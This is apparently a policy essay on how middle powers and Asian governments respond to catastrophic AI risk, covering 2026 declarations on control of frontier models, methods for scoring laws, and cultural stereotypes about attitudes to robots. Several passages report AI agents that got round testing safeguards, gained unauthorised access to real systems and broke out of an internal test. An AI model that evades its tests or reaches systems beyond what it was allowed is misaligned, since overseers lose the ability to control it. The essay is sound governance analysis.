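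Middle powers could also serve as neutral evaluators or hosts. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes a world divided between an American model of AI governance led by technology firms and investors, a Chinese one led by the state, and a European one based on rights and levels of risk. States that belong to no camp can broker between them. Neither an American nor a Chinese lab is likely to let the other country's officials test its model, but both might accept a test in Singapore. Hass (2025) argues that aligning exclusively with one side would leave Southeast Asian governments with fewer options and put them in danger, which gives them another reason to stay acceptable to both.

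Middle powers do not have to stay neutral. A Chatham House commentary suggests that they could work with labs on either side, such as Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek, on smaller and cheaper models. It also praises the United Arab Emirates for siding with the United States from a position of strength, as the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build AI data centres. The Emirates still signed the September call for testing, which the United States did not sign.

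Protection against dependence is the weakest of these benefits. Around the time of the June cut-off, Washington also temporarily barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues. They advise middle powers to look for chokepoints, meaning parts of the AI supply chain that the leaders can't easily replace. South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chip-making equipment might make Washington hesitate before a cut-off, but a team of evaluators would not. Evaluators can still tell their government whether an open-weight model is capable and safe enough to replace one it has lost access to. That protection is useful but limited, and it fits the advice from Winter-Levy and colleagues to gather information and hedge.

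### The case that they lack leverage

The columnist Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), written after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November. He argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how this dependence could end neutrality. A great power could offer a country access to its AI in exchange for resources or manufacturing capacity, on condition that the country shut out the rival's technology. A country that accepted would no longer be a credible judge of both sides' models.

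Other governments also lack the legal authority to give orders to American labs. They can only bar companies from selling untested models in their own markets, and whether this works depends on the size of the market. Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with a country's test would cost a lab 2% of its revenue. If the country supplies only 1% of that revenue, the lab is better off leaving, and the country loses the model. If ten such countries jointly require the same test, leaving would cost the lab 10%, so it is better off complying.

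Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve some freedom of choice if they act together. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* adds that countries without frontier labs still largely determine how AI affects people's lives, because most people live in them. A coalition of these governments would be hard to hold together if a lab offered one of them early access to its next model.

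### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The text and first signatories of the September appeal are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. Its signatories began with the benefits of AI and then turned to recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They did not name OpenAI or Anthropic, but this plainly refers to the incidents that the two companies had disclosed in July. They insisted that AI remain under human direction, oversight and control, and made three requests:

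- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- Members of the United Nations should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution. It would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

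Much of the Call suits a country that is behind in AI. The testing would fall mainly on frontier labs, and the signatories said that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. The Call does not limit how capable a model may become. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states, but the Call does not specify what they would do there.

Japan, South Korea and India were not among the first signatories, although the catch-up logic suggests they should have liked such a text. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later and named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the main absentees. The count may be higher because a country signed late or because Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed, was counted twice.

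### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, President Macron of France held a meeting on AI security with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it under a slightly different name. It is longer than the September text and more explicit about the danger. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them.

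A second group of commitments concerns responsibility. Governments recognised the need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test. Developers also acknowledged the danger that people could strip safeguards from open-weight models, and recognised that companies need real-time monitoring and must protect staff who report problems.

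The third group covers warnings. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories endorsed rapid alert systems, but they committed only to exploring whether a mechanism for sharing news of control incidents would help. The new international institution in the September text has no counterpart here.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA considered it weak. Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part. Still, a meeting that France called got OpenAI and Anthropic to promise a shutdown mechanism for their internal work. Both had publicly supported stricter rules two months earlier, so the promise may have been a small concession.

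Sources disagree on whether Japan signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes six countries but not Japan, with a note that the statement remained open to new endorsements. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had not signed. But Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government on 10 November, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. Most likely, Japan joined a few hours late and Ziegler relied on the first list. The Tokyo developer Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. Singapore and South Korea are on neither.

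### What the signatories have in common

The table combines the first list for the September call with the Dutch list for Paris.

| Signed | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| The September call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
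| The Paris Declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Neither | China, India, South Korea, United States, and most other countries |

The September list gives some support to the cultural explanation that Asian traditions dampen fear of uncontrolled machines. Of its 20 countries, 13 are Western (11 in Europe, plus Canada and Australia), four others have Muslim majorities, and two are mostly Christian countries in Africa. Singapore is the only one where Buddhist, Confucian or Hindu traditions are strong.

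But the list also reflects who asked whom to sign. The leaders of Norway and Finland come first, out of alphabetical order, which suggests that they organised the appeal, and four of their Nordic and Baltic neighbours signed it. Sweden and Lithuania did not, and theories about religion or robots can't explain why Norway signed and Sweden didn't. Culture also can't explain why Japan, where the cultural argument should apply best, signed the text that names loss of control.

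Alliances are a poor predictor of which countries signed in September. Twelve of the 20 signatories have a defence treaty with the United States, but so do Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, which stayed out. Among the signatories, South Africa belongs to the BRICS group with China and Russia, and Kazakhstan belongs to a Russian-led military alliance. Population is a slightly better predictor, because every signatory has fewer than 90 million people, while the United States, China, India and Japan each have more than 100 million. But Britain, France and South Korea have fewer people than Germany, which signed.

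The groups differ most clearly in their AI industries. Every large country absent in September either had a lab at or near the frontier or was spending heavily to build competitive models. A government in that position might expect mandatory testing to apply to its own companies one day. It would find the Paris text easier to sign, because developers promise in it to support outside evaluation only in line with existing arrangements. France, Britain and Japan did sign it. This pattern fits the structural explanation, but with exceptions. Canada, Germany and the Emirates have ambitious developers and accepted the stronger text, while most countries have no AI industry to protect and signed neither.

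### Diplomacy and concern

Fifteen countries that signed in September are missing from the Paris list seven weeks later. Germany, Denmark and Singapore probably did not all stop worrying about frontier AI in that time. They may not have been invited, disliked the wording, or seen no use in a second signature. That same week, the Emirates joined a different French-backed declaration, on protecting children from unsafe AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

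Some governments may also have stayed away because they wanted to lead their own effort. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* was about the September absence of France, which hosted the rival text. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the September call that he wanted to use his country's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement. Japan hopes to host an AI summit soon. These plans fit this explanation, but none of the three governments has publicly given them as its reason, and the reasons of China, India and South Korea are just as unclear.

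Counting signatures on AI declarations can be misleading, since it would have marked the United States and Britain as unconcerned after an earlier declaration in Paris. In February 2025, 58 countries backed that text, which called for open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, had warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain's complaint was almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said the text dealt too little with the harder questions about national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

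China and India signed in 2025, when the language was about responsible AI, but signed neither text in 2026, when it was about control. The catastrophic-risk framing may have put them off, or they may have seen mandatory testing as a tool for the current AI leaders.

Leaders' own statements are better evidence, though they have limits too. At the Paris meeting, Takaichi named loss of control as a new security challenge, alongside AI's use in cyberattacks. In the same remarks, she announced the plan for a summit and linked AI cooperation to a free and open Indo-Pacific, the long-standing slogan of Japan's foreign policy (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026).

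### Strategic adoption and real belief

A government adopts a safety agenda strategically if it does so mainly for what other countries and companies will give it in return, and sincerely if it would do much the same without any reward. Takaichi's remarks contain both a fear and a diplomatic aim, and most governments probably have similarly mixed motives.

Commitments made for strategic reasons sometimes last. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act mainly to get its post-war borders recognised, and in return it accepted human rights promises that its leaders did not expect to matter much. The next year dissidents in Moscow founded a group to monitor those promises, and similar groups soon formed elsewhere. By contrast, Japan renounced war as an instrument of policy when it signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in 1928, but invaded Manchuria three years later. One difference is that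 people inside the Soviet Union could use the Helsinki promises to try to hold their government to account.

A safety institute could have a similar effect, more quietly. A government might found one to win a seat in a network, but the engineers it hires may then test a model and see it do something alarming. When they brief a minister, the minister has a reason to worry that comes from the country's own tests rather than from foreign news. If the next government looks for savings, the institute's staff can explain why the work matters. But this depends on the engineers staying. If companies and ministries lend staff for two years and then take them back, much of the knowledge leaves with them.

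Some evidence would help tell the cases apart. The Paris signatories promised to publish evaluation results and set up channels for whistleblowers, so within a year or two anyone can check whether Japan has done either. Spending on work that foreign diplomats never see, such as training evaluators or drafting emergency plans in the local language, is better evidence than spending on a conference. How a government treats unwelcome results is also useful evidence, because a government that delays a domestic company's model after a failed test, or criticises a lab whose cooperation it needs, is giving something up for safety.

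While the rewards continue, governments that believe in the danger and governments that don't will often behave the same way. The clearest test would come if the rewards stopped, for instance if American labs withdrew access or the summits moved on to another subject. A government that had adopted the agenda only as a strategy should then let its institute shrink, and the cultural explanation also predicts a return to old priorities. If the institute keeps its budget and staff, officials have probably come to believe in the danger.

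## Is the concern missing, or only the wording?

All five governments in the comparison signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the declaration's signatories acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. At home, officials in these countries rarely used such language. If they were worried but chose other words, the cultural and structural explanations have less to explain than it seems.

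Counting words such as "existential" measures how often officials use the catastrophic-risk framing, but not how concerned they are about the risk. A ministry that fears an AI-assisted attack on the power grid may publish a guideline on "resilience". Another ministry may have no such fear and still sign a declaration about catastrophe because its allies did.

### One danger under several headings

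*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from places without a frontier lab, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India. It identifies four different ways of dealing with loss of control. Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and kill switches. India's 2025 guidelines call for human approval of critical actions that an AI system takes by itself. The European Union's code of practice commits developers who sign it not to proceed in certain circumstances. Someone who searched only for the phrase "loss of control" could easily miss most of these measures.

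Singapore's ministers also used mild language after the incidents of July 2026. In September the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's to give people confidence in the technology (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Her wording sounds like responsible AI, though aviation regulators have the power to ground a type of aircraft. A few days later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight" (AsiaOne, 2026, *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control*). In October Teo called companies' existing safeguards insufficient because malicious users can switch to openly available models (CNA, 2026, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*).

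Other writers describe severe misuse as a problem of crime and security. *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) discusses frontier AI in terms of scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, terrorist groups and Chinese espionage. It warns that cheaper hacking tools could help less skilled groups attack critical infrastructure. Such attacks could be catastrophic, unlike even the largest online fraud.

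### Reasons to choose milder words

Officials seldom explain why they left a word out, so we mostly have to infer their motives. The best-documented reason is that a ministry writes about what falls within its remit. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, and almost four in five of them existed before they took on AI work. A cybersecurity agency can tell a bank to fix its software, but it has no mandate to prevent human extinction, so it writes about software. South Korean guidelines for the financial sector ask companies to report AI incidents that could grow into "systemic risk", which presumably means a risk to the financial system.

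Officials also have to think about their audience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a barrier to AI adoption, and a minister who wants companies to adopt AI can present safety as a way to remove it. A minister who wants data-centre investment has an obvious reason not to dwell on mass death, although evidence of this motive is harder to find.

Fear of causing alarm may matter too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a "cry wolf" effect, in which too many unreasonable warnings make all talk of existential safety seem inflammatory. An official who expects to need the public's trust in a real emergency might save the strongest words until then.

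Western governments also avoid certain words. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration has avoided the term "safety". In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute still tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so a drop in uses of "safety" would not show that British concern had fallen.

Finding hidden concern would not settle whether the cultural or the structural explanation is right. A government body might not mention catastrophic risk because its remit is narrow, which is a structural reason, or because it is reluctant to alarm the public, which could be a cultural one.

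### Safety and security in three languages

The British renaming is hard to see in Chinese, because 安全 (*anquan*) is the usual word for both "safety" and "security". Translated with that word, the engineers' slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" becomes "if it is not *anquan*, it is not *anquan*". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) defines safety as keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and security as keeping threats in the surroundings from harming the system.

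Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers say they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could still install a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the reviewers' documents call this only an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may recheck the list of hazards and never ask how the company verifies its updates. Zhao bases this argument on engineering standards and does not test whether reviewers make this mistake. Zhao says Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security but have to explain it each time.

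Zhao's solution is to use 安保 (*anbao*) for security. The same characters would mislead Korean and Japanese readers. In Korean they are read *anbo* and mean national security. In Japanese they are read *anpo*, an abbreviation many people associate with Japan's security treaty with the United States.

Japanese and Korean cause problems of their own for anyone who counts words:

- The Japanese for safety, 安全 (*anzen*), is also the first half of 安全保障 (*anzen hoshō*), national security. A computer search for "safety" will therefore count passages about defence. It will also miss the name of Japan's AI safety institute, which spells the English word "safety" phonetically as セーフティ.
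- Korean distinguishes safety (안전, *anjeon*) from computer security (보안, *boan*) and national security (안보, *anbo*), but a translator may render both *boan* and *anbo* as "security". An English reader then can't tell whether a Korean committee on "AI security" deals with hackers or with armies.

### A way to score documents

Recording what a document would make people do is a better method than counting words. Several researchers have built scales for this. The MIT project behind *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) scored more than 1,000 documents from 1 to 3 on how fully they cover each of 24 types of risk. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) separates risks that a policy only mentions from those for which it sets clear requirements.

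The scale below applies the same idea to catastrophic risk. A document gets no points for an item that it leaves out.

| Item | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Unspecified risks or accidents | Severe or society-wide harm | Loss of control, mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks |
| Thresholds and tests | A threshold that singles out some models | A required test of the model | A test for one of the named hazards |
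| Duties | A recommendation | A binding duty | A binding duty with a fine or an order to stop |
| Money and staff | An existing authority does the work | A dedicated body does it | A stated budget or number of posts |

The named hazards come from Chin (2025), *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which also lists environmental and geopolitical risks. Including those two would give points to almost any climate or defence policy.

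South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is a good first test. Its official English title includes the phrase "the Creation of a Foundation for Trust". Article 32 requires AI companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety accidents. A decree limits the class of high-performance models to those that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, are state of the art and meet a severity test. Article 40 lets the science minister order a company that breaks the law to "cease or correct the violation". *The Law of Stop* (2026) interprets this as a power to halt a high-impact AI service until the required safety measures are in place.

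The Western passage is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the South Korean figure. Developers must test these models by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which can fine them.

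| Item | South Korea, Articles 32 and 40 with the decree | EU, Article 55 with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 2 | 2 |
| Thresholds and tests | 1 | 2 |
| Duties | 3 | 3 |
| Money and staff | 1 | 2 |
| Total out of 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Uses of "existential", "catastrophic" or "extinction" | 0 | 0 |

A word count classifies both passages as unrelated to catastrophe, yet both put binding duties on the developers of very capable models. The South Korean law is worded particularly mildly, even though it lets a minister stop a service. By contrast, the Bletchley Declaration would get 3 points for hazards but at most 1 for duties, because it is not binding.

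However, the individual rows matter more than the total. A South Korean company could probably comply with Article 32 without ever testing whether its model helps people make a pathogen, because the law doesn't mention pathogens. The EU's voluntary code of practice names loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it includes tests of how much a model would help an attacker. Counting the code would raise the EU's first two scores to 3. South Korea's strong duties therefore show that its legislators took powerful AI seriously, but they don't show that the legislators were considering the risk of mass death.

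Some of these scores are debatable, so two people should score each document separately, in the original language, and compare results. They also need to know how officials use their powers. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a Japanese guideline that gets 1 point for duties may have more effect than a law elsewhere that gets 2.

### What content analyses have found

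Schwab and colleagues looked for substance as well as vocabulary and still found little about catastrophe. Among provisions on assessing risks to a whole sector or society, 21 dealt with fundamental rights, 11 with loss of control and 11 with weapons of mass destruction. Every provision that called for assessing loss of control before a model's release came from the EU. Outside the EU, only Singapore's voluntary AI Verify framework called for a pre-release assessment of the weapons risk. There were only four tests of whether people can stop or override a system, one from India and three from New South Wales.

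So milder wording hides some Asian attention to these dangers, but not a large body of work. The gap is not unique to Asia either. In the whole sample, only one of 127 prohibitions concerned weapons of mass destruction. Nearly three quarters of the provisions against loss of control came from the United Arab Emirates, although none of its national documents was binding.

Documents on safety institutes follow the same pattern. Only the EU's code and the British institute's account of its methods included tests of how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. None of the institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India has the power to act on its own results.

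This is a useful baseline because the researchers stopped collecting documents on 30 July 2026, before governments had much time to react to that month's news. But they left out defence and national security documents, where a government might well discuss biological weapons. They also recorded the legal powers of public bodies without their staff or budgets. Nobody on the team was fluent in Korean, so they relied on AI-assisted translation, which they checked with experts.

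National AI strategies are a poor place to look for fears about AI. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) identified twelve objectives in such strategies and found that economic competitiveness and scientific leadership were central. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that African governments, in their strategies, treated AI primarily as an opportunity for development and mostly discussed near-term risks. Nigeria and Rwanda share few traditions with Japan or Singapore, so the absence of catastrophic risk from an Asian country's strategy is weak evidence about Asian culture.

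*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words appear near "safety" in policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest was "health" in the EU, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. None of the five closest words in any of these places refers to extinction or loss of control, so even American officials mostly meant something else by safety.

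But the American result is fragile because, unlike the European and Chinese results, it seems to rest on a single use of one word. Guo and Zhang moved a 15-word window through each text, so a word that occurs once appears in 15 overlapping windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15.

### Mistaking routine security for alarm

A search for concern expressed in different words can also overcount it. Siddiqui and colleagues coded 44 American and Chinese documents, 30 of them Chinese, in the original languages. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, had tested AI models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. Such a test can show that a chatbot produces forbidden text, but not whether the model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search would, so counting it as a test for weapons risk would overstate the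 concern.

Findings can also depend on when a document was written. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in one draft of a standard, then removed the mention from a later draft. A coder who read only the earlier draft would have reached the opposite conclusion about the committee from one who read only the later draft. CAICT later renamed the category that contained hazardous chemicals "bottom lines/red lines", which may mean that its testers had begun to treat those chemicals differently.

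"Controllable" can also mislead. Chinese officials have long used 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*), "secure and controllable", for technology that does not leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers. "Human oversight" often has an ordinary meaning too. Article 34 of the South Korean law requires it for high-impact AI, which includes systems used to decide on loans and jobs. A bank can comply by having an employee review loan decisions, which has little to do with stopping a system that resists shutdown.

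A simple check is to replace "AI" with "software" in the passage. "Protect the software from unauthorised access" still makes sense, so the original was probably routine security advice. India's rule about autonomous critical actions is more specific to AI, because ordinary software doesn't choose its own actions. The Emirati ban on AI that deceives people is a borderline case. Schwab and colleagues count it as loss of control, but it could apply to a lying chatbot that anyone can switch off.

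Singapore's statements from autumn 2026 are also mixed. Chee (2026), in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*, reports that Teo wanted stronger cyber defences, human oversight and clear limits on AI. Stronger cyber defences would make sense without any fear of loss of control. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that, four days later, her ministry was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as systems become more autonomous. That is closer to a concern about loss of control, although the same report dealt with cyberattacks by unsupervised agents, which people might well be able to stop.

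### What real absence would look like

A lack of documents is weak evidence of a lack of concern, especially where governments write little about AI risk of any kind. Chua and colleagues reviewed 11 Southeast Asian countries and identified national AI risk management plans as a gap. A country without such a plan will also have no plan for loss of control, even if its officials worry about it.

Stronger evidence would come from places where officials were able to act on a worry. Suppose a safety institute has skilled staff, a discretionary budget and access to a frontier model. If it repeatedly tests the model for rude answers but never for help with pathogens or resistance to shutdown, its leaders probably don't consider those dangers important. The evidence would be stronger still if the country's cybersecurity and defence agencies had no plans or exercises for such events, though outsiders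 may be unable to find out.

The most direct way to find out would be to ask officials anonymously, in their own language and without using the word "existential". Researchers could describe an AI system that copies itself to other computers and can't be shut down, then ask officials in Seoul, Tokyo, Singapore, Delhi and London how likely it is within ten years and how much of their budget they would spend on preventing it. If the answers in Tokyo and London were similar, the difference between their documents would come from wording, remit or resources. If officials in Tokyo gave much lower probabilities than those in London and would spend almost nothing, the concern would be missing in Tokyo.

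## Stereotype and hindsight in explanations of national attitudes

An Asian ministry may write mildly about AI because its remit is narrow or because it chooses its words cautiously, but many commentators cite national character instead, saying that people in East Asia are calm about AI because of Buddhism, Confucianism or a love of robots. Such a claim only redescribes the calm in cultural terms unless different facts would have counted against it.

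Essentialism treats a nation or region as having one fixed character that explains what its people think. A post-hoc explanation is one made after the outcome is known that would have fitted the opposite outcome equally well. The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone. The claim "Koreans are born optimists, so no Korean will ever fear AI" is essentialist but not post hoc, because one Korean who fears AI would refute it. Saying that a minister warned about AI to win votes involves no national character, but it is post hoc if the speaker would also have explained the minister's silence as a way to win votes.

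### Explanations that fit either outcome

Writers have previously used Confucian values to explain opposite economic outcomes. The sociologist Max Weber argued in *The Religion of China* (1915) that these values had helped to keep capitalism from developing in China. By the 1980s Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore had grown rich, and other writers credited Confucian values.

It is just as easy to do this with AI. Neo-Confucian thinkers have no creator God and draw no line between mind and matter, so an artificial mind should not offend them. But Confucians also care about order and proper authority, so a machine that disobeys its makers should appal them. Buddhism can also be used to explain either attitude. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, suggest that a lifelike android would threaten Japanese people's sense of self less than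 Westerners', partly because Buddhists already regard the mind "as restless and uncontrollable as a wild monkey". But someone who believed that might also refuse to build an artificial mind, for fear that it would be uncontrollable too. An opponent of dangerous AI could also cite the Buddhist prohibition on slaughtering sentient beings.

Some writers reach the same conclusion from opposite premises. In 2023, a blogger at Zbigatron noticed a poll in which Asians and South Americans liked AI more than Europeans and Americans did. The blogger suggested that Descartes and the Enlightenment had taught Westerners to think of people as automata, which a better machine could surpass. About 600 students in India and the Philippines had seemed to the blogger to have a deeper sense of human uniqueness. The blogger admits to perhaps "clutching at straws", though most people who make such arguments don't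 acknowledge this possibility. Yam and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that Asians accept machines because their traditions don't place humans above everything else. Japan was also the one Asian exception in the poll, and most Filipinos are Catholic.

### Regions, averages and neighbours

An author who treats Asia as one unit can contradict the evidence on a particular country. Frimpong writes in his abstract that Asia and Africa focus on worries such as technological dependency, state control and lost jobs. But his "Asia" consists of Japan and China, and in his entry for Japan he reports little fear of losing jobs to AI.

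Another error is to infer what a person believes from a national average. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, group membership accounted for only 5% of the variation in how much people wanted to control AI, so an engineer's being Chinese is weak evidence of how much control she wants. The error matters especially in AI policy, because a country's rules may be written by a few dozen officials who weren't chosen to represent the average citizen.

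Neighbouring countries are also not independent cases. The statistician Francis Galton made this objection in 1889 to an anthropologist's comparison of marriage customs across hundreds of societies, some of which might have copied one another. Norway, Finland and four of their neighbours signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, but the six signatures probably came from one diplomatic effort, in which case they are not six separate pieces of evidence that northern Europeans fear AI.

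Finally, a cultural trait that stays constant can't explain a change in attitudes. Shinto might help to explain why Japanese leaders rarely spoke of loss of control before 2026, but not why Prime Minister Takaichi did so in November 2026.

### Does Japan love robots?

The most thoroughly tested claim is that the Japanese love robots. The Japan Times (2014) traced this love to the mechanical puppets (*karakuri ningyō*) of seventeenth-century theatres. It also cited a humanoid robot from 1928 and the Astro Boy and Doraemon comics.

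Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, gave a questionnaire to 53 Japanese participants, 24 Dutch participants and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. The participants, mostly university students, rated 14 statements, such as "I am concerned that robots would have a bad influence on children". The researchers had expected the Japanese participants to be particularly positive, but this group was more worried about robots' effect on society than the others.

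A larger survey followed, with 467 people from seven countries. About half came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robotic dog. The table gives the average scores reported in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007), on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score means a more negative attitude.

| Country | People | Share from Aibo communities | Interacting with robots | Robots' social influence | Emotions and robots |
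|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Bartneck and colleagues concluded that Japanese people were concerned about robots' impact on society and especially about the emotional side of dealing with them. Their averages support only the claim about emotion, since Japan was the third least negative of the seven countries on social influence. The averages also partly reflect who answered, since robot-dog enthusiasts liked robots more and made up a much larger share of the American and Japanese samples than of the Mexican one.

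In their introduction, the researchers mentioned Buddhism and Confucianism as possible reasons why the Japanese would be unconcerned about artificial life. After finding that the Japanese were concerned, they suggested that people in Japan had seen enough robots to know their shortcomings. They thought that Americans might be the least negative because they are used to technology and "easy going when it comes to talking to new people". If Americans had been the most negative, the researchers could have cited *The Terminator* as the reason.

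MacDorman and colleagues set a better example by stating five hypotheses, all based on stereotypes in Western news media, and testing them on 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. Besides a questionnaire, they used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words. Participants pressed one key for robots or weapons and another for people or harmless objects, and then the pairings changed. Someone who is faster when robots and weapons share a key probably associates the two.

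The Japanese academics had far more experience of robots than the Americans, as the researchers had predicted. They reported liking robots more, but the gap between Japanese and American men was only about half a point on a seven-point scale. On the speed test, both groups found humans more pleasant than robots by about the same margin, and the Americans associated robots with weapons only somewhat more strongly than the Japanese did. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that these differences were too small to show that Japan is a robot-loving society. Academics are not typical citizens. The comparison of women is especially weak because 95% of the Japanese participants were men.

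In earlier interviews, Japanese roboticists often mentioned Shinto animism as a reason their country accepted robots, but none admitted to believing in it.

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, a later comparison of Dutch and Japanese participants, pointed in the opposite direction from the 2005 survey. Across two experiments, 320 of 669 recruits completed both a questionnaire and a speed test. The Japanese were less negative about emotions in one experiment and about interaction in the other, but the overall difference was not statistically significant in either. The speed test again showed no clear national difference. Bartneck and colleagues had attributed Japanese worry to long exposure to robots. The later researchers found less worry, yet wrote that "the explanation might in fact be the same". Exposure could make people both more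 critical and more comfortable, but if it can explain either result, it doesn't help predict which one to expect.

### Who promoted the image

If ordinary Japanese people are not unusually fond of robots, their reputation for it needs another explanation. *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (Šabanović, 2014) draws on other historians' work to describe this reputation as partly an invented tradition, a recent practice that people present as ancient. In the 1930s, popular pictures of robots often showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. Mechanical puppets had fallen into relative obscurity before the 1960s, when they resurfaced as evidence that Japanese technology did not simply derive from foreign inventions.

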